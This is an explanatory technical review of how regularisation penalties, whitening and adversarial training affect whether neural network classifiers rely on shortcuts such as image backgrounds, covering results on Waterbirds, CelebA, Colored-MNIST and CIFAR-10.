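# Regularisation for robust, fair and causally sound features in neural networks

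## What trustworthy features are and what a regulariser can change

A neural network classifier assigns a label to an input, such as a photograph, using patterns it found in labelled examples. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the network's weights to make its average error on those examples as small as possible. ERM doesn't restrict which patterns the network uses, so the network can reach a low training error with patterns that predict the label only in the training data, or that track a person's race or sex. A regulariser, or penalty, is a term added to the training objective that favours some solutions over others. The research described below uses regularisers to steer networks towards better patterns.

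### Birds and their backgrounds

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, a dataset that has become a standard test case. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes of ocean, lake or forest. The task is to label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

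A feature is a pattern in the input, or a direction in the network's internal activity, that the prediction can depend on. In Waterbirds, the bird's appearance is a core feature, because its link to the label holds wherever the model will be used. The background is a shortcut, an easily learned feature that predicts the label in training but whose link to the label can change in use. Examples that share both a label and a shortcut value form a group, so Waterbirds has four groups. An environment is a part of the data collected under one set of conditions, such as at one hospital. If the bird photographs came from two parks, and bird and background matched 95% of the time in one and 80% in the other, each park's photographs would be an environment. A distribution shift is any difference between the training data and the data the model is used on.

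Average accuracy is a poor measure of reliance on the background, because most birds appear on a background that matches their type. Sagawa and colleagues therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. After ordinary training, a ResNet-50, a common image network, reached 97.3% on average but 60.0% in its worst group, on a task where guessing gives 50%. Worst-group accuracy depends on the training recipe. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) reports 74.1% for the same architecture, also after ordinary training.

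Which feature counts as core depends on the task. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, point out that if the task were to classify habitats, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird would be the shortcut. They also distinguish correlations that exist in the world from those that data collection creates. Waterbirds live near water, so even a perfect sample of nature would contain the correlation between bird and background. If a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures, better sampling would remove that correlation.

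### Robust, fair and causally sound

"Trustworthy" covers three properties that people often treat as one. A feature is robust if small changes to the input do not change the prediction based on it. It is fair if using it does not make the prediction depend wrongly on a protected attribute such as race. It is causally sound if it stays linked to the label across the conditions in which the model will be used. The background in Waterbirds fails only the causal condition, since it involves no protected attribute and changing a few pixels does not turn a forest into a lake.

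Training for robustness can make that failure worse. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) examined twenty networks that had undergone adversarial training, in which each training image carries a small alteration chosen to cause the largest error. Ten were trained against ℓ2 alterations, which limit the overall size of the change, and ten against ℓ∞ alterations, which limit the change to any single pixel. After fitting a new final layer on Waterbirds, the team compared accuracy on birds that matched their background with accuracy on birds that did not. All ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks had a larger gap than ordinarily trained ones. The team also gave small training images a slight red or green tint that usually matched the class. The more reliably the tint predicted the class, the better the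 trained networks withstood attacks, as long as the same link held in the test images.

This conflict does not always arise. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) find that ℓ∞ perturbations reduce reliance on the shortcut when its correlation with the label is moderate, and even when the correlation is strong if the core feature is easier to separate than the shortcut. Their evidence comes from a theoretical model and synthetic data.

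A feature can also be causally sound and unfair. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus et al., 2017) describes a lender who predicts default from employment. Losing a job makes default more likely, so the link is causal. But if prejudiced employers turn away qualified applicants of one race, the loan decision reflects that prejudice. The prediction fails the paper's criterion, counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person would have received the same prediction had their protected attribute been different. *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification* (2020) disputes this criterion with the example of an insurer who predicts accidents from driving ability. A severe visual impairment lowers driving ability and is a protected disability, so the prediction violates counterfactual fairness, yet most people would think it fair to consider driving ability.

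Fairness and robustness sometimes coincide. CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, has 1,387 blond men among its 162,770 training images. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network to recognise blond hair, and its accuracy was 94.8% on average but 41.1% in its worst group. The shortcut is gender, so a network that relied on it less would be both fairer and more robust to distribution shift. *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* (2022) argues that the causal structure of the problem determines many such connections, so a penalty meant to improve one property may not improve another.

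### What the penalty strength trades

Most methods in this field fit one formula. Training looks for the weights θ that minimise

L(θ) + λ · Ω(θ),

where L is the average loss on the training data, Ω is the penalty and λ ≥ 0 is its strength. At λ = 0 this is ordinary training. As λ grows, the network gives up more fit to the labels in exchange for a lower penalty. Whether the exchange helps depends on which examples the network stops fitting.

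A penalty on the size of weights makes a model simpler, but which simple model results depends on the loss. Sagawa and colleagues showed this on Waterbirds with a ResNet-50, for which the usual penalty is the sum of squared weights with λ = 0.0001. When they raised λ to 1.0, and lowered the learning rate to keep training stable, average test accuracy fell from 97.3% to 95.7% and worst-group accuracy fell from 60.0% to 21.3%. With the weak penalty, the network had fitted every training image, including the rare mismatched ones. With the strong penalty it could no longer do so, and it fitted the rare groups poorly because they barely affect the average loss. When the team replaced the average loss with the loss of the worst-off group, the same increase in λ raised worst-group accuracy from 76.9% to 84.6%.

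Some procedures turn out to be penalties in disguise. For linear regression on Gaussian data, Moayeri and colleagues prove that the adversarial training loss equals

c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖)²,

where σ² is the ordinary squared error, c₁ and c₂ are constants, and ε, the permitted size of the alteration, does the work of λ. The norm ‖θ‖ depends on the type of alteration, and it explains the results on backgrounds. Suppose a core feature and a shortcut have the same scale and are almost perfectly correlated, so that a total weight of 1 on either or both predicts the label. Against ℓ2 alterations the norm is the Euclidean length of the weights. Putting everything on the core feature costs 1, while splitting the weight equally costs only about 0.71, so the penalty favours using the shortcut as well. Against ℓ∞ alterations the norm is the sum of absolute weights, which is 1 either way. The shortcut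 then gains an advantage only if its scale is larger, because a smaller weight on it has the same effect.

Regularisers can suppress useful signal when the concepts behind the core feature and the shortcut are entangled, as Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) observe in their survey, *The Clever Hans Mirage*. This can happen even when the penalty is well aimed.

### Why the data cannot name the shortcut

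To aim a penalty, a designer has to know which feature is the shortcut. Training data alone cannot settle that, however much of it there is. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show this with two yes-or-no features, X₁ and X₂, and a yes-or-no label Y. They give two causal models of how the data arose, each with two equally large environments:

| | X₁ matches Y | X₂ matches Y |
|---|---|---|
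| Model A, environment 1 | 75% | 80% |
| Model A, environment 2 | 75% | 90% |
| Model B, environment 1 | 80% | 85% |
| Model B, environment 2 | 70% | 85% |

In model A, X₁ causes the label Y and has a stable link to it, while in model B X₂ does. Once the environments are pooled, the two models produce identical data, so no algorithm given only inputs and labels can tell them apart. Under either model, both features match the label in 63.75% of cases, only X₁ in 11.25%, only X₂ in 21.25% and neither in 3.75%.

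Lin and colleagues then built both versions with images of coloured digits, where X₁ is the digit's shape and X₂ its colour. In the test data, the unstable feature matched the label only 10% of the time. Ordinary training relied on colour in both versions, and scored 14.5% when shape was the stable feature and 80.1% when colour was. EIIL, which infers the environments from the behaviour of an ordinarily trained model, scored 67.2% when shape was stable and 17.8% when colour was. Invariant risk minimisation, which received the true environment labels, did reasonably well on both, with 66.4% and 84.7%.

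The example generalises. Lin and colleagues prove that for any data of this kind, another causal model yields the same distribution with different stable features. Alavi quantifies the consequence for the case of one core feature and one shortcut. The inputs on which these features disagree are the same under both causal models but have opposite labels, so any classifier's accuracies on them under the two models add up to 100% (for example, 90% and 10%).

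Targeted methods therefore need side information beyond inputs and labels, such as masks, groups, environments, causal estimates or a reference model. Methods that appear to do without it instead assume something, typically that networks learn the shortcut before the core feature. EIIL's 17.8% resulted from this assumption being false. Fairness requires still more, because the designer needs both a causal model and an ethical judgement about which causal routes from a protected attribute to the label are acceptable. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) calls this the "no fair lunch" problem.

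### Families of penalties and what they need

| Penalty family | What it makes costly | Side information |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, outputs and correlated features | Large weights, overconfident outputs, features that duplicate one another | None |
| Input sensitivity | Changes in the loss or prediction after a small change to the input | None beyond the type and size of change |
| Explanations | Attributions that disagree with human marks of what is relevant | Masks or similar marks |
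| Environments | Differences between environments in the loss or in the best classifier | Environment labels, or a variable from which to infer them |
| Causal knowledge and edited inputs | Disagreement with estimated causal effects; different predictions for an input and its edited copy | Causal estimates, or edits that preserve the label |
| Fairness | Dependence of the prediction or representation on a protected attribute | The protected attribute, at least in training |
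| Language-model fine-tuning | Drift away from a reference model | The reference model |

The families overlap. For example, *Enhancing Model Robustness and Fairness with Causality* (2021) proposes a regulariser that uses causal knowledge and is meant to improve both robustness and fairness. Its motivating example is a film-review classifier that treats the word "Spielberg" as a sign of praise because the word happened to appear in positive training reviews.

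An example from Kusner and colleagues shows why a fairness penalty needs the attribute it protects. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer who sets prices by car colour without considering race therefore overcharges members of that race. In a linear model, adding race to the regression removes the unfairness, because the regression can then correct for the part of the colour preference that comes from race.

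Side information can help even when it is inexact. In another CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender labels with a related label, whether the person wore lipstick, and four irrelevant attributes. Training on the worst-off group still reached 78.9% across the original groups, compared with 86.7% with the true labels and 37.8% for ordinary training under the same weight penalty. Side information can also be easy to obtain. For example, Lin and colleagues suggest inferring environments from when or where each example was recorded.

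The table's entry "None" needs a qualification because someone has to choose λ, usually by comparing accuracy on held-out validation data. The Waterbirds validation images are balanced across backgrounds and have group labels, so choosing λ by worst-group accuracy uses side information even when the penalty uses none. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that most applications would have only a skewed validation set, which would make the choice harder and noisier.

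### Features a network represents and features it uses

A typical classifier has many layers that turn the input into a list of numbers, called the representation, and a final layer that weighs those numbers to produce a prediction. The network represents a feature if a simple classifier can predict the feature from the representation. It uses the feature if changing the feature changes the prediction. A penalty may act on which features the network represents or on which ones it uses.

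On Waterbirds, much of the problem is how the final layer uses the features the network has learned. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) found that ordinary training produces a representation of both bird and background, but the final layer gives the background too much weight. Refitting only that layer can therefore help. How much weight a feature gets also depends on its scale in the representation, because a weight penalty favours directions with large variance, where a small weight has a large effect. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) rescales the representation to give every direction equal variance, which makes the final classifier rely more on the core feature. The gain was weaker on MultiNLI, a language task, where the directions of large variance need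 not coincide with the shortcut.

Other networks never learn the core feature. Alavi compared two cases in which the final layer was refitted on images with randomised shortcuts. On a Waterbirds variant with an added watermark, refitting raised the worst-group accuracy of an ImageNet-pretrained network from 66.5% to 95.7%. For a network trained from scratch to tell cats from dogs with four artificial shortcuts present, refitting reached only 19.0%, while retraining the whole network reached 71.3%. According to the theory in *Freeze then Train* (2022), ordinary training learns the core feature only when that feature is much less noisy than the shortcut. If the network has not learned the core feature, a penalty on the final layer cannot make the model use it.

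A network can represent a feature without using it, so finding a shortcut in the representation does not show that predictions depend on it. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) describes a network trained to classify clothing images that had been coloured at random. Colour carried no information about the label, yet a linear classifier could still read it from the network's internal activity.

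Attribution is one way to examine directly which features a model uses. It scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the prediction. The simplest version is the input gradient, the derivative of the model's output with respect to each pixel, which is largest where a slight change in the pixel would change the output most. Attribution scores need their own faithfulness tests, which check that the scores match what the prediction depends on. They also work poorly when the core feature and the shortcut occupy the same pixels, as a digit's shape and colour do. For such cases, *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) measures how strongly individual neurons respond to the class on test data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

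## General penalties on weights, outputs and correlated features

The most common regularisers penalise large weights, large outputs or correlated features, without using any information about which feature is the shortcut. Whether this reduces reliance on the shortcut depends on how ordinary training leads a network to use some features over others when all of them fit the labels.

### Why ordinary training picks the easy feature

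Neural networks tend to rely on simple features even when a more complex feature predicts the label better. Researchers call this simplicity bias. Definitions of "simple" vary, but many refer to features that account for a large share of the variance in the data.

Part of the cause lies in the loss. Take a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and a network whose output f(x) is a score with the sign of the predicted class. The usual loss on one example is

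log(1 + exp(−m)), where m = y · f(x).

The example's margin, m, is positive when the prediction is correct and grows with the network's confidence. The example's influence on the next update is proportional to 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is 0.5 at m = 0 and less than 0.007 at m = 5. Once the network classifies an example correctly and confidently, that example has almost no further effect on training.

Suppose a network learns the background in Waterbirds first. The images with matching backgrounds soon have large margins and stop contributing to the gradient, although they could have taught the network the bird's shape. This is gradient starvation, which Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2021) analyse in *Gradient Starvation*. They approximate a very wide network by a model that is linear in its weights. If s₁ and s₂ are the strengths of two features in the training data, and z₂ is the trained network's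 response to the second, then the first feature starves the second when

dz₂ / d(s₁²) < 0,

so that strengthening the first feature weakens the response to the second. They prove that this happens when the first feature is stronger and the two overlap slightly in the examples that contain them.

A small experiment by the same team suggests that standard regularisers do not prevent it. A network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary between two classes of points in the plane. When the team shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, the retrained network used only the horizontal axis. Weight decay (an L2 penalty on the weights), dropout, batch normalisation and longer training did not restore the curve.

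Starvation does not fully explain shortcut learning, because the examples that the shortcut gets wrong still have a high loss, and the core feature would fit them. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* how a model can fit these examples without the core feature. They trained a linear model with 300 inputs on 1,000 examples. The core feature was one input that equalled the label exactly. Another input was a shortcut that matched the label's sign 90% of the time and was ten times larger in scale. The remaining 298 were random noise. The model reached 100% accuracy in training, but less than 40% on test data where the shortcut matched only 10% of the time.

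This happens because training favours large margins. When a linear model can separate the classes, gradient descent on this loss converges to the direction of the max-margin classifier, which has the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. If the shortcut has a scale of ten, a weight of 0.1 on it gives the matching examples the same margin as a weight of 1 on the core feature. The shortcut misclassifies the mismatched examples, but the model can memorise each of them by its own pattern of noise. With d inputs, memorising raises the margins of these examples in proportion to d and disturbs the margins of the others only in proportion to √d. Puli and colleagues prove that the shortcut ends up with more influence than the core feature if fewer than a tenth of the examples are mismatched, the shortcut's scale is large enough and there are enough noise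 inputs. The result can hold even when the model has fewer weights than training examples, and they observed the same reliance on the shortcut with an L2 penalty.

These proofs concern linear models or linear approximations. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, June 2026) proves a similar result for a two-layer nonlinear network trained with standard stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights on small batches of examples. Each input is a list of d values, all +1 or −1. The label is the XOR of the first two values, which is +1 if they differ and −1 if they agree. Neither value alone predicts the label. The third value is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a small share of examples.

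The proof follows the weights of each neuron through training. In a very short first phase, each neuron's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as its output weight. The shortcut weight then grows exponentially. The weights that would compute XOR grow by a similar factor per step, but from increments about √d times smaller, so they stay much smaller. Soon the predictions depend on the third value alone. For the rest of training, the shortcut weight grows more slowly, and the large margins it has produced shrink the gradient for XOR exponentially. After as many steps as SGD would need to learn XOR without a shortcut, accuracy approaches 100% on the matching examples and 0% on the mismatched ones as d increases.

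The theorem requires the share of mismatched examples to shrink faster than 1/log d, so it describes extreme correlations. In simulations with 100 inputs and a larger share of mismatched examples, some neurons began to learn XOR at around step 500, while others kept the shortcut. This split between neurons would explain why refitting only the final layer can work so well on Waterbirds.

### Penalties on the weights

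The two standard weight penalties are

L2: Ω = Σ wᵢ²  and  L1: Ω = Σ |wᵢ|.

Because L2 squares each weight, it favours many small weights over a few large ones. L1 favours solutions in which most weights are exactly zero.

Two variants use side information. The EYE penalty ("expert yielded estimates") needs a list of features that experts know to be causes of the label. With w_K for the weights on those known features and w_O for all other weights, it is

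Ω = ‖w_O‖₁ + √(‖w_O‖₁² + ‖w_K‖₂²),

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values and ‖·‖₂ the Euclidean length. It is meant to keep the known features in the model and to push the other weights towards zero. Causal-effect regularisation is an L2 penalty in which each squared weight has its own multiplier, equal to 1 divided by an estimate of that feature's causal effect on the label. A feature with almost no estimated effect therefore has a very expensive weight.

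An example with two features shows how these penalties differ. Suppose the target equals a core feature U, and a shortcut S also equals U throughout training. Any weights w_U and w_S that sum to 1 then fit the training data perfectly, so the choice between them depends only on the penalty. When the model is deployed, S changes sign. The table also covers the case where S has twice the scale, S = 2U, and a perfect fit requires w_U + 2w_S = 1.

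| Penalty | Weights on U and S if S = U | Output after S reverses | Weights on U and S if S = 2U | Output after S reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 and 0.4 | −0.6U |
| L1 | Any split that sums to 1 | Between −U and U | 0 and 0.5 | −U |
| EYE, with U listed as known | 1 and 0 | U | 0.4 and 0.3 | −0.2U |
| L2, 1,000 times heavier on S | 1000/1001 and 1/1001 | 0.998U | 0.996 and 0.002 | 0.992U |

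The first two rows follow the same arithmetic as adversarial training against ℓ2 and ℓ∞ alterations. With equal scales, the two halves of the L2 solution cancel when S reverses, so the model outputs zero. If S = 2U, L1 puts all the weight on the shortcut, and the prediction becomes the exact opposite of the correct one when S reverses. EYE protects a known core feature when the scales are equal, but a shortcut of twice the scale still produces most of the output. Only the penalty with the heavy multiplier works in both cases, and a designer can set that multiplier only by knowing, or correctly estimating, that S has almost no effect on the label.

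### When weight penalties remove a shortcut

Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) compare the same four penalties in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* They divide the inputs of a linear model into known core features C (those a designer has listed), unknown core features U, and shortcuts S. The model receives U and S mixed together, as it would if they came from a pretrained network. The L1 and L2 penalties apply only to this mixture.

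Their first proposition is that L1 and EYE can increase the weight on a shortcut, while L2 and causal-effect regularisation never leave it with a larger weight than it would have had without a penalty. The proof for L1 uses two perfectly correlated features, as in the example above. The claim about L2 and causal-effect regularisation is too strong, because the proof shows that certain combinations of weights shrink, and a single weight can still grow. For example, let U and S each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and let the label equal U. Least squares gives S a weight of 0, whereas L2 with λ = 1 gives it about 0.13.

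The second proposition asks when a penalty removes the shortcut completely. It considers one feature of each kind, with S = δ_C·C + δ_U·U and a label equal to β_C·C + β_U·U. A weight of s on the shortcut can replace a weight of δ_C·s on C and δ_U·s on U. If all the coefficients are positive, the conditions come out as follows:

- L1, applied here to all three weights, removes the shortcut only if δ_C + δ_U ≤ 1. Otherwise the replacement is cheaper than what it replaces.
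- L2 removes it only if δ_C·β_C + δ_U·β_U = 0, which is impossible with positive coefficients. When C and U are uncorrelated and equally variable, the condition means that S has no correlation with the label in the first place.
- EYE tolerates more than L1, by an amount that depends on the true weights. If β_C = β_U = 1 and δ_U = 0.5, L1 removes the shortcut for δ_C up to 0.5 and EYE for δ_C up to about 1.2.
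- Causal-effect regularisation comes closer to complete removal as the multiplier on S increases.

Hong and colleagues conclude from this that L1 succeeds if the data are standardised so that every feature has variance 1, because then δ_C + δ_U = 1. That does not follow when C and U are uncorrelated, because unit variance then requires δ_C² + δ_U² = 1, and two positive coefficients that satisfy this equation add up to more than 1.

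Their experiments on synthetic data used standardised inputs and the label Y = 4C₁ − ½C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂. The shortcut took three forms in training and was random in the test data:

- With S = 1.5C₁ − 0.5C₂, which depends only on known features, all four penalties worked. Weights on C cost nothing under L1 and L2, so the model had no reason to use S.
- With S = −0.5C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂, only causal-effect regularisation worked. L1 gave S all the weight that belonged to U₁ and U₂, because one weight could replace two. L2 spread the weight across all three. Under L1, L2 and EYE, the predictions depended more on S than they did without any penalty.
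- With S = Y plus random noise, again only causal-effect regularisation worked.

In another test, the team varied the correlation between U and S. At a correlation of 0.41, the mean squared error on test data was 0.24 without a penalty, 0.24 with L1, 1.48 with L2 and 5.89 with EYE, compared with 0.0002 for causal-effect regularisation. L1 kept the test error at zero up to a correlation of 0.33. The training error was close to zero in every case, so it did not reveal the higher test errors.

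The most important result for neural networks is that the methods that had worked in the linear model failed in a multi-layer network, even on the easiest of the three shortcuts, the one built only from known features. The network's first layer had ten neurons, and Hong and colleagues applied the penalties to that layer's weights. They suggest that depth weakens the penalty, and they advise using simpler models with these penalties. Depth can have this effect when, for example, later layers that the penalty does not cover multiply a small first-layer weight back up.

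They also fitted linear models to features from three real datasets:

- In Colored-MNIST, the task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Colour matched the class in every training image and was reversed in the test images. With a suitable λ the penalties worked. Raising λ from 0.001 to 0.1 improved the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, by nearly 0.9.
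- In MultiNLI, the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Negation words went with contradiction in training and with entailment in the test data. Values of λ above 0.01 reduced the weight on the shortcut but also made the predictions worse.
- In MIMIC, a database of hospital records, the task was to predict the length of a stay in intensive care. The team generated ten shortcuts from the length of stay itself, and these proved hard to suppress.

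L1, L2 and EYE did part of their damage on MultiNLI by suppressing core features. On both MultiNLI and Colored-MNIST, they pushed the weights of the unknown core features towards zero while the shortcut weights still varied. Colored-MNIST results did not suffer, probably because the known features were enough to identify the digit. When a designer can list only some of the core features, these penalties are therefore likely to remove useful signal along with the shortcut, or even instead of it.

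These experiments are better evidence of how penalties fail than of how often they fail. Hong and colleagues constructed every shortcut and made most of them far stronger than natural ones. For Colored-MNIST and MultiNLI, the known features came from networks trained on data without the shortcut, which a designer would rarely have. In MIMIC, a variable counted as known if its correlation with the length of stay exceeded 0.1, which does not make it a cause. Causal-effect regularisation also succeeded partly because the team set the effects by hand in the synthetic, Colored-MNIST and MultiNLI experiments. They gave the shortcut an effect of 0.001 and every other feature an effect of 1, which made the shortcut's penalty 1,000 times heavier.

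### Penalties on the output

Spectral decoupling, which Pezeshki and colleagues propose as a remedy for gradient starvation, penalises the network's scores instead of its weights:

loss + (λ/2) · Σ f(xᵢ)².

This penalty raises the loss for highly confident predictions, so an easy feature cannot increase the margins without limit. Examples that the network already classifies correctly keep contributing to the gradient, and the network can continue to learn other features from them. In the analysis of very wide networks, the penalty removes the coupling through which learning one feature suppresses the learning of another. The penalty would not help in the two-feature example, because every pair of weights there gives the same training outputs.

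In one version of Colored-MNIST, colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time in training but 10% of the time in the test data. Ordinary training reached 23.7% test accuracy and spectral decoupling reached 68.4%. Invariant risk minimisation, which needs environment labels, reached 67.1%, and a network trained on grey images reached 73.0%. Every method had its settings tuned on the test environment, so the team presents the result only as a sign that spectral decoupling can control which features a network learns.

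The network trained with spectral decoupling had still learned the shortcut. When the team removed the digits and left only the reversed colour, it and the ordinarily trained network both scored 9.4%, so both relied almost completely on colour. But only the ordinarily trained network was confident in its predictions. With spectral decoupling, a digit's shape could therefore outweigh the colour when a digit was present. If the core feature is missing or unclear in an image, a model trained this way will presumably still follow the shortcut.

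On CelebA, spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. The variant used in this test pulls the scores towards a target value instead of zero. Each class has its own λ and target, so the designer has to choose four settings instead of one.

Puli and colleagues reach a similar remedy from their analysis of margins. A model that relies on the shortcut has larger margins on matching examples than on mismatched ones, so a loss that makes all margins equal discourages the model from using the shortcut. Their MARG-CTRL losses fall as a margin grows up to a threshold and rise beyond it. In their linear setting, with fewer inputs than examples, they prove that a classifier with equal margins on all examples uses only the core feature. The proof assumes that the core feature determines the label exactly. Without shortcut labels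 in training, these losses matched or beat methods that train two models in sequence and take more computation, on several image and language tasks.

### Evening out correlated features

Another approach changes the features themselves, so that a weight penalty no longer favours the shortcut. To see why this could help, describe a linear model by the directions in which its inputs vary. If direction k has variance σₖ², and vₖ is the model's weight on that direction after rescaling it to variance 1, then the L2 penalty equals

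Σ vₖ² / σₖ².

The L2 penalty for relying on a direction with variance 100 is therefore a hundredth of the penalty for relying equally on a direction with variance 1. Whitening removes this difference, along with the correlations between features. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* shows that, for a linear model on centred data, spectral decoupling with a target of zero is the same as L2 on whitened data.

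Whitening the representation before refitting the final layer raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points compared with no preprocessing, and by 23.6 points compared with standardising. Standardising was about 10 points worse than no preprocessing. It equalises the variance of each coordinate but leaves the correlations between coordinates, and a shortcut that many coordinates share keeps its advantage. Whitening's gain on MultiNLI was smaller and not statistically significant.

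Whitening can also amplify noise that the classifier can use to memorise the training examples. This happens when the number of features is close to the number of examples, because some directions then have almost no variance in the sample and whitening rescales that variance to 1. The whitening paper uses a corrected estimate of the variances to reduce this problem. If the core feature lies in a direction of large variance, whitening also removes that advantage.

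*Mitigating Spurious Features in Contrastive Learning with Spectral Regularization* (Ghanooni, Mustafa and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea behind whitening during training, rather than after the network has learned its representation. Contrastive learning trains a network on unlabelled images by giving altered copies of the same image similar representations. Ghanooni, Mustafa and colleagues found that networks which later fail because of shortcuts rely early in training on a few dominant directions of the representation. Their penalty needs no labels and pushes the variances of all directions towards equality. It improved robustness and transfer to new tasks with two common methods, SimCLR and SimSiam.

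In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) uses a related penalty on similarity between the representations of networks in an ensemble, to encourage them to learn different features. On image classification under distribution shift, linear classifiers fitted to the combined representations did substantially better than those fitted to an ensemble whose networks differed only in their random initialisation. In language modelling, none of the many versions Yunis tried beat this kind of ensemble.

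## Penalties on sensitivity to small input changes

Another way to regularise a network is to penalise how strongly its output responds to small changes in the input. Researchers developed most of these penalties to defend against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered in ways that people barely notice but that make the network answer wrongly. Many researchers have also expected the penalties to produce better features, reasoning that a network that ignores imperceptible changes must rely on what people see.

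### Gradient and Jacobian penalties

The input-gradient penalty adds the squared length of the loss gradient with respect to the input:

L(x, y) + λ · ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖₂².

Drucker and LeCun introduced the penalty on the size of the input gradient in 1992 as "double backpropagation". One backward pass computes the gradient for each pixel, and another computes how to change the weights to shrink that gradient. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) treats this as a special case of a penalty that can also be limited to marked regions of the input.

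In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) tested the penalty on small networks that classify images of digits and letters. The penalised networks resisted adversarial examples made to fool other networks, often better than adversarially trained networks did when the changes were large. They were more vulnerable to examples made to fool them.

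The penalty has a loophole. For a two-class network with score f and margin m, the length of the loss gradient is

‖∇ₓf‖ / (1 + eᵐ).

Training can shrink the gradient of the loss with respect to the input by making the score less sensitive to the input, but also by making the network more confident, which enlarges the margin. The Jacobian penalty avoids the second effect by using derivatives of the class scores instead of the loss. It is the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian J, the table of derivatives of every class score with respect to every input.

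That sum also equals the sum of the squared singular values of J, which are the factors by which J stretches changes in different directions. Noack, Ahern and colleagues point out in *Training Deep Neural Networks for Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* that an attacker benefits when these values are uneven. Singular values of 5 and 0 give the same penalty as 3 and 4, but the worst change of a given size has a larger effect with 5 and 0. Making all the values equal would not be ideal either, because a classifier has to respond more to some features than others.

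### Adversarial training as a penalty

Adversarial training replaces the loss on each example with the loss after the worst permitted change δ:

max L(x + δ, y), where every |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

In practice, an algorithm searches for δ in a few gradient steps.

This acts as a penalty in linear classification as well as in linear regression. Let f(x) = w·x + b. The change δ adds y · Σ wᵢδᵢ to the margin m. To reduce the margin as much as possible, the attacker moves every input by the full ε in the harmful direction, so δᵢ = −ε · y · sign(wᵢ). Each input then lowers the margin by ε|wᵢ|, and the loss becomes

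log(1 + exp(−(m − ε‖w‖₁))).

The worst change therefore reduces the margin by ε times the L1 norm of the weights. This reduction can be large even when ε is tiny, because it adds up over all inputs. For example, a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. If the weights have an average absolute value of 0.001 and ε is 4/255 of the brightness range, the margin falls by about 2.4.

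By the same argument, the adversarial loss for other networks is approximately L(x, y) + ε‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖₁ when ε is small. The second term is an input-gradient penalty of strength ε. Unlike a plain L1 penalty on the weights, it almost disappears for examples with a large margin.

### Robust and non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) makes the best-known argument that adversarial training changes which features a network uses. It defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y = ±1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each input. A useful feature is non-robust if the attacker can make the average negative. Ordinary training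 rewards any useful feature, so on this account networks are vulnerable because they learn real patterns that people cannot see.

To test this, the team built new training sets from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The "robust" set was meant to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network uses:

1. Take a training image x, for example of a dog, and an unrelated image x₀.
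2. Change x₀ by gradient descent until the adversarially trained network represents it almost as it represents x.
3. Add the changed image to the new set with the label "dog".

Any other feature of the new image comes from x₀, so it should not help predict the label. A new network given only ordinary training on this set was accurate on the original test images and resisted some attacks. With an ordinary network in step 2, training on the resulting set produced an accurate network with almost no robustness.

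Another experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough to learn from. The team altered each image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, and then labelled it with that class. To a person, the images look mislabelled, such as a dog labelled "cat". When the team chose the new classes at random, a network trained on these images still reached 63.3% accuracy on normal, correctly labelled test images, where guessing gives 10%. In another version, the team replaced each class with one fixed other class. A network that learned the visible features would then get nearly every test image wrong, but the trained network reached 43.7%.

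According to Ilyas and colleagues, Gabriel Goh found that the alterations in the random version leak a small amount of robust information about the new label. This is less of a problem for the fixed version, because its visible features point to the wrong class.

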